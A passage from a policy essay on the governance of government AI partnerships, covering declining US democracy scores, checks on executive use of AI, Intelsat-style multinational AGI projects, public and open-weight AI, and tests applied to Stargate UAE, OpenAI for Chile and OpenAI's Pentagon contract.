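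Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, also found a decline, though a smaller one. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that the American score is the lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002. The country has lost 12 points over two decades, under presidents of both parties. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States full marks for electing its president and Congress fairly, but only 2 points out of 4 for whether those representatives determine policy, citing gridlock in Congress and more than 220 executive orders in one year.

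The V-Dem score fell by 24% and the Freedom House score by less than 4%. They differ partly because V-Dem gives more weight to checks on the executive. Many of the rights that Freedom House counts changed little. Both indexes show that the balance between the president and Congress got worse, the change that matters most for power within the country.

The ratings depend on judgement, and people dispute them. V-Dem puts the American score for 2025 between 0.51 and 0.62, a range that should contain the true value about two times in three. Doubling the margin gives a rough 95% range of 0.46 to 0.68, all of which is still below the 2024 estimate. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little of the worldwide decline that experts reported. They suggested that the experts might have become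 more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that they had found little sign of this.

V-Dem's publications differ in tone. Nord and colleagues write that democracy for the average person in the world is back to its 1978 level, and that American democracy is being "dismantled". V-Dem's steering committee, in a statement on the same data, stresses that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. Both global claims can be true because the 1978 comparison gives populous countries more weight. The committee agrees that the decline in American democracy is the country's largest since 1789.

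HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* reports that American cuts to foreign aid affected Freedom House, although the organisation's annual ratings receive no government money. If a grievance over the cuts influenced the American score, the effect was probably small, since the score fell by only 3 points.

Neither rating yet reflects the congressional elections of November 2026. V-Dem assesses elections only in years when a country holds them, so its 2025 figures still use its assessment of the 2024 vote, which it considers free and fair. The American score could therefore rise or fall substantially in the next edition.

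These scores came out after Hendrix objected that American democracy was faltering. He also quotes Marietje Schaake, a Stanford scholar and former member of the European Parliament. She goes further, arguing that by supporting the Trump administration, American technology companies are "actively contributing" to the unravelling of an international order based on law and democracy.

Hendrix's objection weakens the "democratic AI" label, because a product does not become democratic when its supplier partners with a government that is becoming less democratic. Schaake's charge requires evidence that the companies' support made a difference. Hendrix recalls Sam Altman telling Trump at a White House event that Stargate could not have happened without Trump, but that compliment is weak evidence of harm. The charge would be much stronger if a company's products had helped the administration get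 around Congress or the courts.

Defenders of partnership can reply that institutions outlast administrations. A company that works with the United States works with a state whose voters can replace the president, and many democracies have recovered from worse. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free since. Poland began to weaken its democratic institutions in 2015 and changed course after the opposition won the 2023 election. Brazil also changed course after Jair Bolsonaro lost in 2022, and its courts later convicted him of an attempted coup.

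But these recoveries were slow and incomplete. Poland's score is still below its 2015 level, and Nord and colleagues note that American democracy survived Trump's first term without fully recovering. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, as Amodei thinks possible, the administration in office could use it before the institutions have recovered. Later administrations would also inherit the tools, including any surveillance system that an earlier president ordered for a narrow purpose.

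None of this makes China a better partner, since Freedom House gives it 9 points out of 100. But OpenAI claimed that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI, so the US can also be compared with other democracies. Finland scores 100 and New Zealand 99. Neither has a frontier developer, so an American company's practical choice is mostly how closely to work with its own government.

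### Checks on an executive that uses AI

Legislation binds every supplier at once, so an agency cannot look for a more willing company. Congress could prohibit the analysis of purchased data on Americans or refuse to pay for military AI that lacks certain safeguards. But the president can veto such a law, and Congress is the check that has weakened most. The House of Representatives held 362 votes in 2025, its second-lowest total since 2001, and at one point its speaker kept it out of session for 54 days.

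Courts have been more active, though often too slow. Freedom House reports that judges upheld many challenges to the administration's actions, but that the Supreme Court often let the measures stay in place until a final ruling. In August 2025 the administration cancelled billions of dollars of foreign aid that Congress had approved, and the Supreme Court let the cancellation proceed without deciding whether it was legal. An AI system could review millions of people's files in the time a court takes to schedule a hearing.

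Audit logs could give judges and legislators better evidence. A log can record what an official asked a model, what the model answered and which other software it used. Suppose a tax agency uses AI to choose 5,000 people for investigation. The log would show an instruction to target donors to the opposition, but judges and legislators would learn less from it if the official asked the model to select certain postcodes without giving a reason.

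It also matters who keeps the log, because an agency that controls its own records can delete them or refuse to hand them over. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, may not be independent enough to keep it, since Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. The president would find it harder to suppress a copy held by a court or an arm of Congress, but Congress would probably have to pass a law to require one.

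Courts and legislatures need access to the AI as well as the records. A committee with six lawyers cannot read ten million entries, and it will struggle to question an agency's account of a model it has never used. Giving courts and legislatures the same models as the executive would also reduce exclusive access, the third risk factor for a coup.

Finally, developers can train models to refuse unlawful orders. Like a soldier's refusal, this check works when the order is given and doesn't depend on Congress or a court acting in time. But lawyers often disagree about what is lawful. In March 2025 Trump ordered that voters must prove their citizenship. A federal court permanently blocked the order in October, and the government appealed. If an official had asked a model in April to draft the detailed rules, its response would have depended on a guess about how the courts would rule. A company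 that trained the model to decide such questions would be making legal policy for the country.

A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Models could refuse to help detain legislators, cancel an election or defy a final court judgment, which most citizens would recognise as attacks on the constitution. But an official might split the work into harmless-looking pieces, and an agency that holds the model's weights could train the refusal away. The Pentagon might also object, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon could treat built-in restrictions as a supply-chain risk. Developers may therefore need a law that protects them when they build in such refusals.

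### OpenAI's help for the overseers

In its national security principles of July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that giving any government powerful AI "risks concentrating power". On 18 August it announced plans to support bodies that oversee government use of such AI in democracies, with $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products over the next year.

OpenAI also wants to test tools that help reviewers examine the records behind AI-assisted decisions, similar to the audit logs described above. It says that people in authorised institutions must still judge whether the government acted lawfully. Those institutions would control the evidence and findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models where feasible.

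These terms are sensible, and the need is real, because manual review cannot keep up with software that makes thousands of decisions an hour. But $5 million is small next to the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, which alone was worth up to $200 million. Part of the $5 million will also be credits, which presumably cost OpenAI less than their stated value.

The announcement left out much of what an overseer would want to know. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, notes that the announcement named no recipients or countries, gave no criteria for choosing them, and listed no pilot projects under way. The site adds that a supplier's training and tools cannot replace independent evaluation.

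The larger problem is that OpenAI sells AI to agencies while also equipping the people who are supposed to catch those agencies misusing it. A tool that flagged many abuses could embarrass an important customer and draw attention to faults in OpenAI's own products. Even without sabotage, the reviewer's tool and the agency's system may both overlook the same mistake if they use the same model. Reviewers who depend on free credits may also hesitate to criticise OpenAI when those credits are about to run out.

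Letting the institutions keep the evidence protects them from interference by OpenAI, but it does not protect the public from a government that wants to hide the results. Only authorised officials will have access to the findings. This is normal for secret work, but if the executive decides who is authorised, it can choose its own reviewers.

Congress could avoid most of these conflicts by funding its overseers' technical staff itself and requiring that their tools run on a different company's model from the one under review. It could start with its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which already has a framework for examining the governance, data, performance and monitoring of AI systems. According to Diario TI, the office warns that auditors cannot always see what goes into these systems or how they work. OpenAI could help by giving the auditors its technical documentation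 and the right to test its models, without requiring them to become customers.

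## Arrangements that share control among several countries

Congress, courts and auditors check an American president from inside the United States. Other governments could check him from outside if they owned part of an AI project and could vote on its decisions or switch it off. No partnership described so far gives them that kind of control. Chile can end its partnership with OpenAI, and the Emirates can shut down a data center, but neither has a say in what OpenAI trains next.

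Two proposals would each create a joint project to build frontier models. One is an alliance run by the United States. The other copies Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built the first global satellite network for telephone and television. Countries could also cooperate without the United States, run AI as a public service, or use models whose weights anyone can download.

| Arrangement | Who funds it | Who hosts it | Who votes | Who can veto | Who can leave |
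|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-government partnership, such as Stargate UAE | The host and the companies | The host country | Nobody; contracts and licences decide | Washington over chips, OpenAI over models, the host over the site | Either side, though the host loses new chips and models |
| Allied partnership | The US, its allies and companies | The US | Nobody; Washington decides after consulting | Washington | Any ally or company |
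| "Intelsat for AGI" | Members, by share of ownership | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | Countries, with 52% for the US | On major decisions, the US or any four of nine founders | The draft treaty sets no terms |
| Middle-power project | Its members | Its members | Whoever the founding treaty names | The same, plus Washington over American chips | Its members, on the treaty's terms |
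| Public AI | Taxpayers | The state, or a cloud company it hires | The legislature, through budgets and laws | The government that runs it | Any user |
| Open weights | The developer trains the model; users pay to run it | Each user | Nobody | Nobody, once the weights are out | Any user |

### An allied partnership led by Washington

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024), a Cambridge researcher, proposes a public-private partnership among the US government, allied democracies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. His argument starts with cost. If past trends continue, he expects a single frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade and its data centre to cost about ten times as much, which few companies could pay alone.

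People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield prefers to compare it with the F-35 fighter aircraft, because AI has military uses that particle physics lacks. The United States leads the F-35 programme, and its allies take part in tiers that differ in how much each country pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets access. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

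The partnership would begin by promising to buy the next generation of AI chips. It would use them to build one data centre and train one model, with risk assessments and tests throughout. If that went well, members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one.

Allies could use the finished model remotely, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, under inspection. Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations. The US government could end remote access in an evening, as it did with Fable, but a licensed copy in Ottawa would keep running unless the project had built in a way to disable it.

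Belfield considers giving allies equal votes or votes weighted by what they pay, but he thinks the US government would fear deadlock or being outvoted. He expects it to make the decisions itself after notifying or consulting the others. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Allies could object or withdraw.

The right to withdraw is most valuable to a country that supplies something the project keeps needing. If the Netherlands stopped selling its chipmaking machines, the next data centre could be years late. If Canada left after contributing money and researchers, it would lose access to the model and the data centre. Belfield himself cites the precedent of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, but the United States denied them access to the weapon after the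 war.

In a later phase, private projects would join the partnership. Belfield says governments would not have to ban private projects, because chipmakers could sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, or perhaps exclusively. For a company that wants to train a frontier model, the result would be much the same as a ban. He acknowledges that this would concentrate frontier development further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". It might also stifle different approaches and add bureaucracy. He wants Congress and the courts to provide strong oversight to prevent misuse.

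He defends the allied project by arguing that rising costs are already concentrating AI, so it should be compared with a giant project run by one company or one government. He ranks the three on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It ranks below a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

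The ranking on misuse is partly plausible. The Manhattan Project's funding was kept secret from Congress and even the vice president, while the leaders of a project funded by several governments would have to explain it to all of them. A rival would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because Washington would find it hard to win over allies and companies in secret. But these benefits depend on other governments knowing what is happening, and the plan gives those governments no power to stop it. The harm to competition is also greater than Belfield's comparison suggests, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still separate competitors in late 2026.

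### How Intelsat reduced American control

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it chose a joint one, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a system that served mainly rich countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Congress created a private company, Comsat, to work with other nations. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement.

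Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which negotiators based on expected telephone traffic. The agreement estimated those costs at $200 million, so the United States, with 61%, owed $122 million. Its share of the votes then fell in stages:

| Date | American share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61% | The United States made the most international calls |
| 1964–1973, minimum | About 50.6% | Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% in total |
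| From 1973 | At most 40% | The permanent agreement capped it |
| 1996 | 19%, still the largest | Shares followed use, and other countries' use had grown |
| 2001 | No longer applies | Members privatised Intelsat |

The minimum follows from the limit on newcomers. If they took the full 17%, the founders' shares would shrink to 83% of their original size, and 83% of 61 is about 50.6. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but that would put the minimum just below half, and Forethought reports a guaranteed majority.)

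The United States had more than half the votes, so it could win any ordinary decision alone. UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists fourteen kinds of major decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, that needed 12.5 votes beyond those of the largest member. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European support for these. Britain, Canada and Japan together had just over 14 votes, so with their support the United States could go ahead even if France and West Germany objected.

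To prevent deadlock, the treaty also lowered the requirement to 8.5 votes if members had not agreed within 60 days on certain budgets, contracts or launches. The three non-European allies held exactly 8.5 votes, so European governments could delay the United States on these matters but could not stop it if those allies supported it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The United States had a further advantage because Comsat managed the system until 1979.

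Europe accepted these terms because it lacked the technology for a rival network, and because the agreement obliged the United States to call talks on permanent rules, by which time everyone expected Europe to have more bargaining power. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote, moved management to Intelsat and made regional satellite systems easier to set up. It also let members leave. The Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, gave notice in September 1976 and left three months later, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

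Intelsat's record on speed is mixed. Members signed the interim agreement two years after Congress passed the law, and the first satellite flew in 1965. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, about two years later than planned in the treaty, but in time to broadcast the moon landing. The permanent rules took effect four years after the first conference.

By the 1990s Intelsat had 139 members, and some of its owners complained about its "lengthy decision-making process", according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). According to the same report, the owners were mostly state agencies or national telephone monopolies, which often influenced who could do business in their countries. Because they profited from Intelsat, they had reason to keep its competitors out. Intelsat spread power among countries, but it also helped protect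 these monopolies from competition.

### The same model for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" on this history. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the system, and members could not train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

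The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, those that do not attack members or train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies would not vote.

The United States could again win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight other founders would together have 67%, barely enough. But company shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds vote requirement alone. Its partners would then be protected only by the requirement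 that two thirds of the founders agree, which the draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits.

Besides voting, Forethought's plan includes safeguards meant to stop the US government from seizing the project once it succeeds. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

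A kill switch gives New Zealand's prime minister far more power than her country's share of the votes does, but only to stop things. It also gives hackers and blackmailers nine people to target. Belfield describes another method, in which the chips would not start a frontier training run until every party had approved it. He expects this to take further research and does not include it in his own allied project.

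Critics of joint projects worry about theft as well as delay. A reader who commented on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project might find it impossible to stop the technology from spreading. Dividing the model's weights among the member governments would partly address this risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of nine governments has an independent 5% chance of losing what it stores. If each stores a full copy, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 37%. If each stores one of nine pieces and a thief needs six of them, the chance of losing the model falls to about one in a million. But governments that buy the same security software may share the same flaw, and a thief would probably attack when the project puts the weights together, as it must to run the model.

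Countries outside the project would gain money more than influence. Suppose 180 countries are in good standing and one of them has 1% of their combined population. Under the proposed formula, that country would own about 0.08% of the project and receive about $80 million a year if profits were $100 billion. It would have no seat on the board, because a seat requires more than 1% of the investment. A country that lost its good standing would be cut off from all AI-related trade. Restoring its standing would be a major decision, so the United States could block it.

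The timing also differs from the satellite case. American control of Intelsat declined as the technology matured and other countries used it more. The AI treaty would postpone its permanent rules until five years after AGI exists, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. If AGI brings as large an advantage as advocates of a lead expect, the most important decisions would come in those five years, while the United States still had its majority. Forethought recognises that the US government may be unwilling to promise a later reduction if it expects its dominance in AI to grow.

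Forethought mainly answers critics by arguing that each safeguard makes the project less feasible. An American majority makes the project quicker and more acceptable to Washington, while the rules for major decisions still make it harder for one president to control superintelligence. Forethought tentatively calls the project the best feasible option, and lists bureaucracy and concentrated power among its main doubts. Those doubts are serious, since it concluded in 2024 that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good.

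### Middle powers without the United States

Both proposals need Washington's consent. Forethought suggests that other democracies could encourage it by threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company that broke American dominance in large airliners. Belfield writes that such a project could combine Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia.

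The list has a large gap in chip design, which Belfield's own account of the supply chain assigns to American companies such as Nvidia. The machines and factories also use American technology, so Washington can claim a say over where their products go. And Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence. Belfield therefore treats the idea as a second-best option, useful mainly as leverage. Even that use is awkward, because delaying an American project would help China, which many of the same allies fear more.

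Existing efforts are smaller. The Canadian company Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha merged, but that does not in itself give either government a vote. Japan has come closer to independence in hardware. Its Fugaku supercomputer runs on processors designed by the Japanese company Fujitsu, and researchers have trained a modest language model on it. But Japan plans to use Nvidia chips in Fugaku's successor.

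Without American chips or cloud services, middle powers could now supply researchers, electricity, test data in their own languages and small models, but not a frontier model. Supporters of shared arrangements can answer that a model a year behind is good enough for most public services, though not for the banks that wanted Mythos, and that a group of buyers gets better terms than each would alone.

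### Publicly owned AI

A government can also treat AI as a public service. In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) call for an American federal agency to build models and offer them to everyone at a reasonable price. Private companies could still sell theirs, but they would have to match the public model's price, quality and ethical standards. Officials answerable to elected politicians would decide what data to train on and whose interests to protect.

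The proposal is mainly about corporate power. Brazil would find a model owned by the US government no easier to control than one owned by OpenAI. The proposal could also strengthen the executive, because the president would influence the agency that decides how the model behaves. Sanders and his co-authors acknowledge that the agency would face "shifting political winds" and say that its administration must be different, but do not explain how. An independent board with fixed terms would help, though a president who dismisses inspectors general might try to dismiss board members too.

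Money is the other limit. The article suggests an agency on the scale of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. Belfield expected a training run for the generation after GPT-5 to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, excluding the data centre. The agency might afford one run at the bottom of that range and little else. Sanders and colleagues reply that federal agencies already run space telescopes and nuclear weapons programmes, and that publicly funded projects can survive setbacks that would make a company give up.

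Smaller countries have tried cheaper approaches. Taiwan spent more than $7 million on a language model to counter models from mainland China, building on weights that the American company Meta had released. In 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model with open weights and training data, trained on a public supercomputer with Nvidia chips. A Swiss ministry can run Apertus without an American cloud company or anyone's permission, but training a much larger successor would require more American chips.

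### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads control further than any treaty could. A government that has downloaded the weights does not need a vote to protect its access, because nobody can take its copy away. Residents can also inspect a public copy and test whether it favours the government. The government can run its copy without an American cloud company, though few countries can replace the hardware without American chips.

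Because publication is permanent, the developer also cannot cut off a secret police force or a criminal group that misuses the model. Defenders of publication answer that the same models help people find and repair flaws, and that keeping them secret leaves them with a few companies and governments. This argument is persuasive when published models add little to what attackers can already do. It is much weaker for a model that could help design a biological weapon, because one successful attacker matters more than many careful users.

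Joint projects would not necessarily publish anything. Under Forethought's rules, releasing weights is a major decision, so the United States could veto it. As a compromise, Belfield's licensed copies would let allied countries run and adapt the model while inspectors watched for theft and dangerous modifications. However, an ally's security service would still need to let the inspectors in.

### Which kinds of power each arrangement spreads

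| Arrangement | Power between countries | Power within a country | Corporate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership | Spreads access among allies; decisions stay in Washington | Allies may expose misuse, but the president still decides | Concentrated in one project and its contractors |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Spreads vetoes among nine founders; concentrates power over everyone else | Limits the US executive on major decisions, but not how members use AI at home | Concentrated in the contractors |
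| Middle-power project | Spreads it most, if the project works; chip design stays American | Depends on each member's institutions | Adds a competitor |
| Public AI | Little change unless countries share the model | May strengthen the executive | Spreads it |
| Open weights | Spreads use; chips and future models stay concentrated | Strengthens citizens and security services alike | Weakens developers more than chipmakers |

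Countries could combine some of these arrangements. Belfield would allow public agencies to hold the licensed copies, so an allied project could supply a public service in each member country. If Canada then fell out with the United States, Canadian hospitals could keep using the model on computers in Canada, but they would still need US agreement to get the next model.

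## Criteria for judging a partnership

Most governments will never get to design a jointly owned AI project. They will instead receive an offer from one company or country, and their legislators, courts and voters will need a way to judge it. Three published standards can help. OpenAI wrote one for its own security work, the United Nations wrote one for business in general, and a group of researchers wrote one for decisions about AI.

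### OpenAI's principles for security work

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published principles describing which national security and law enforcement uses of its models it will support. OpenAI writes that the core question is who decides how governments use AI, for what purposes and within what limits. It answers that accountable democratic institutions should decide, rather than unaccountable regimes or a small group of private actors.

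OpenAI argues that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves and to understand what they are regulating. But it admits that putting this AI in the hands of "any government" risks concentrating power and threatens the checks and balances on which accountability depends. That warning covers democratic customers, including the United States, and OpenAI concludes that partnerships should strengthen oversight as well as supply tools.

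The United States still has a special place because it is OpenAI's home jurisdiction and its laws bind the company. OpenAI also expects to give priority to American allies, but "alliance or partner status is not enough on its own". It concedes that some important allies do not fit a framework based on democracy. For these allies, strategic alignment may be a factor but should not be decisive. OpenAI will also consider how the country is governed, whether it protects individual rights, how strong its oversight and laws are, and what could go wrong with the particular deployment. Meeting these criteria only makes a partner eligible. Each use must still comply with the principles, and OpenAI may suspend or end a partnership after sustained breaches.

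This is a sensible list, but it has no minimum standard and doesn't weight the criteria, so OpenAI could use it to justify either accepting or refusing a partnership with the police of an allied monarchy. The partners OpenAI has announced for cyber defence are easier cases. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) names Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, along with European Union bodies.

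OpenAI refuses to support four kinds of use:

- mass surveillance by a government of its own population or of others within its jurisdiction
- decisions about a person's rights, liberty or essential services without appropriate human judgement
- the use of force without such judgement
- attempts to evade the law, elections or oversight

The surveillance ban would protect a Canadian student in Boston, whom the Pentagon contract probably does not cover. The ban applies only to domestic surveillance, so it would not protect her from American agencies once she went home to Toronto. It forbids "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so it could still allow monitoring that an official has authorised and constrained.

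OpenAI's July principles are looser on weapons than the red line it announced with its Pentagon contract in February, which was that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The principles refuse only systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by people, and OpenAI explained that a person need not approve every action. OpenAI calls the two positions consistent. But a drone sent to hunt tanks for six hours inside an area an officer had marked on a map could satisfy the July rule, even though it would seem to break the February one.

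No one outside OpenAI enforces its principles. The company will apply them through an internal process, and it compares the results to common law, in which each decision guides later ones. But courts publish their judgments, while OpenAI promises only to share its precedents "with the company", so an outsider could not tell whether it had accepted a request much like one it had refused the year before. OpenAI brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the drafting and give his independent judgement, but it describes no continuing role for him. It also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, which would supply the outside enforcement that the principles lack.

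### What the other two standards measure

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set a standard for all states and companies, regardless of the supplier's nationality or the customer's alliances, but create no new legal obligations. Under the principles, states should protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and people harmed by a company should be able to get a remedy.

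Under these principles, a company's responsibility goes beyond obeying national law. A contract for "all lawful purposes" allows any legal use, so a supplier that followed the UN standard would need to set its own limits wherever the law permits abuse. That supports Anthropic's view that a supplier may set such limits, though it does not show that Anthropic chose the right ones.

States have duties as buyers and as promoters of exports. A government that contracts out a service affecting people's rights should provide for independent monitoring and avoid contracts that would stop it from passing new human rights laws later. A government that backs companies with export credit should, where appropriate, require human rights due diligence, which means finding out whom a project could harm, acting on the findings, checking the results and reporting them. The American export programme can refer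 companies for federal financing but lists no such requirement.

When a customer commits abuses, the supplier should use whatever leverage it has to stop them and try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm leaving might do. The United Nations also expects companies to consult the people a project may affect and to give them a way to complain. OpenAI describes listening sessions with its employees, but no consultation with people whom security agencies might watch. Its principles include no complaint channel for people the police wrongly detain based on a model's output.

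The UN standard measures harm to people and whether anyone prevents or repairs it. It is much less useful for measuring one country's power over another. A partnership could respect everyone's rights and still leave a country unable to run its tax office without the US government's consent.

The Democracy Levels framework measures who makes the decisions. Ovadya and colleagues modelled it on the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in steps from the driver to the machine. Here control passes from a company or government that decides alone to a democratic process:

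- **Level 0:** the company or government decides alone.
- **Level 1:** a public process gives advice.
- **Level 2:** the public process writes a complete rule, which takes effect unless the company or government vetoes it by a procedure set in advance.
- **Level 3:** the rule is binding.
- **Level 4:** binding processes start automatically in set circumstances, for example before the release of a new model.
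- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

The framework treats the quality of a process separately from its level, using dimensions such as whether participants represent the population, whether they are well informed, and whether the company can legally bind itself to the result. Moving a badly designed process up the scale can be dangerous, because it commits everyone to a poor decision.

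Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, shows why both measurements matter. Ovadya and colleagues put it at level 4 for individual posts, where its rulings bind Meta, but at level 1 for general policy, where it only advises. The board was not designed to be representative. Anthropic once asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose principles for a chatbot. That exercise also reached only level 1, although one of the resulting clauses went into training a model that the public uses.

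OpenAI's 2023 experiments also belong at level 1, since they were advisory. The announced terms of OpenAI for Countries do not give a partner country's citizens even an advisory role in writing the rules for OpenAI's models, which suggests level 0. The level also depends on which country's citizens are counted. If an assembly of Americans wrote binding rules for ChatGPT, Americans would be at level 3, but Chileans would still be at level 0.

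### Eight tests and the evidence for each

None of these standards directly measures whether another government can cut off a service or how rivals will respond to a deal, so the tests below add those questions. Each test comes with evidence that could settle it, because the parties will rarely describe their own deal as unaccountable or hard to leave.

| Test | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
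| Is the partner accountable to its public? | Recent cases in which courts, legislators or voters stopped something the executive wanted |
| Who verifies limits on use? | A named body independent of both parties, with access to usage records and a way to receive complaints |
| Can either side end the deal, at what cost and how fast? | The termination clause, the notice period, and a trial move of real work to another supplier |
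| Can one government cut off the service? | The laws that bind the chip supplier, the operator and the model's owner, and a trial disconnection |
| Do affected countries have a say in the rules? | Votes or vetoes, and a case in which they changed a rule |
| Are the terms public? | The full text with its annexes, and a reason for each deletion |
| Do powers expire? | An end date for permissions and access to data, unless a legislature or another independent body renews them |
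| Does the deal provoke rivals? | Rivals' budgets, deployments and policies before and after the deal |

Practical trials show more about a country's independence than contracts that call an AI system sovereign. For example, a health ministry could switch off a foreign AI service for a weekend and see which hospitals could still schedule operations. Officials also have to ask the cut-off question separately for each layer of the AI stack, because compute can spread to new countries while the same companies keep operating it, as in the Herfindahl example.

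The hardest question to settle is whether a deal provokes rivals. China's military budget may rise for unrelated reasons after an American AI contract. Rivals may also react to a series of deals without reacting visibly to any one of them.

### The tests applied to three partnerships

In this table, "not public" marks terms that the parties have kept back, and "not found" marks terms that may be in print somewhere.

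| Test | Stargate UAE | OpenAI for Chile | OpenAI's Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable partner | No | Yes | Yes, though checks on the president have weakened |
| Who verifies limits | US officials on chips and access; on uses of the models, not found | Left to later contracts | OpenAI; any outside verifier is not public |
| Ending the deal | The host can shut the site; contract terms not found | Cheap for now; notice terms not public | OpenAI can leave after a breach; notice and penalties not public |
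| Cut-off by one government | Yes, by the US | Possible, but little depends on the service yet | The customer is the US government itself |
| Say for affected countries | The Emirates over the site; for other countries served, not found | Chile over its own projects, not over the models | None in the published clauses |
| Public terms | Summary; full text not found | Not public, though journalists have seen the text | Selected clauses; the rest not public |
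| Expiry | New chips generally need new licences; other terms not found | End date not public | Not public |
| Provoking rivals | Possible, because of its size | Unlikely | Possible, because of its military use |

For Stargate UAE, the first two rows matter most. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the programme behind the project as "rooted in democratic values". OpenAI expected 200 megawatts of the planned gigawatt to start running in 2026. People in the Emirates cannot vote out their government, so their protection depends on outside checks. The known American checks concern where the chips are and who may use them.

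Under a demanding rule in its own principles, OpenAI should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. Because the principles cover security and law enforcement, the rule would apply to the Emirati police but not to a Dubai bank using the data centre. Any official who oversaw the police would answer to the same rulers who might order the surveillance, so on a strict reading OpenAI should refuse to supply them. The project is therefore much easier to defend as a service for businesses than as a supplier to the security forces. One published refusal of this kind would give outsiders better evidence of OpenAI's limits than any wording can.

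The Chilean agreement does well mainly because it commits both sides to so little. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) reports that the three-page text, seen by the newspaper El Mercurio, allows the joint committee to recommend projects but not to approve contracts or spend public money. That weakens the objection that a supplier is helping to define the state's needs before any tender, though the committee's recommendations can still shape the tender's requirements.

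Leaving the partnership is likely to become harder over time. Claudia López, a researcher at Chile's national AI centre, told Cooperativa that a company with preferential treatment could become a "privileged supplier" holding a great deal of citizens' data. She also fears that public institutions could lose their own skills by relying on one company. Deputy José Montalva has asked the science ministry what would happen if Chile changed supplier. Nobody can answer that from the memorandum, because it leaves prices, privacy and security to later contracts. El Mostrador reports that the ministry promises to identify the necessary controls before each use. Chile should run the tests again on the first paid contract, which may differ greatly from the memorandum.

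Secrecy is the agreement's clearest failing. The ministry says it cannot release the signed document, according to El Dínamo's *En qué consiste el acuerdo del Ministerio de Ciencia y OpenAI* (2026). El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026) describes a clause that requires the ministry and OpenAI to get each other's written approval for press releases about the deal, except where the law demands disclosure. The duty to protect confidential information continues after the agreement ends.

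The minister, Ximena Lincolao, replied that the agreement was scientific diplomacy, not a purchase. President José Antonio Kast, speaking from China, said that some critics wanted to stay "anchored" in the past (Morales, *Kast defiende acuerdo entre el Gobierno y OpenAI*). Neither reply explains why a non-binding agreement about training should be confidential. Kast's trip fits the judgement that the agreement is unlikely to provoke Beijing, and the agreement's terms leave Chile free to work with Chinese companies too.

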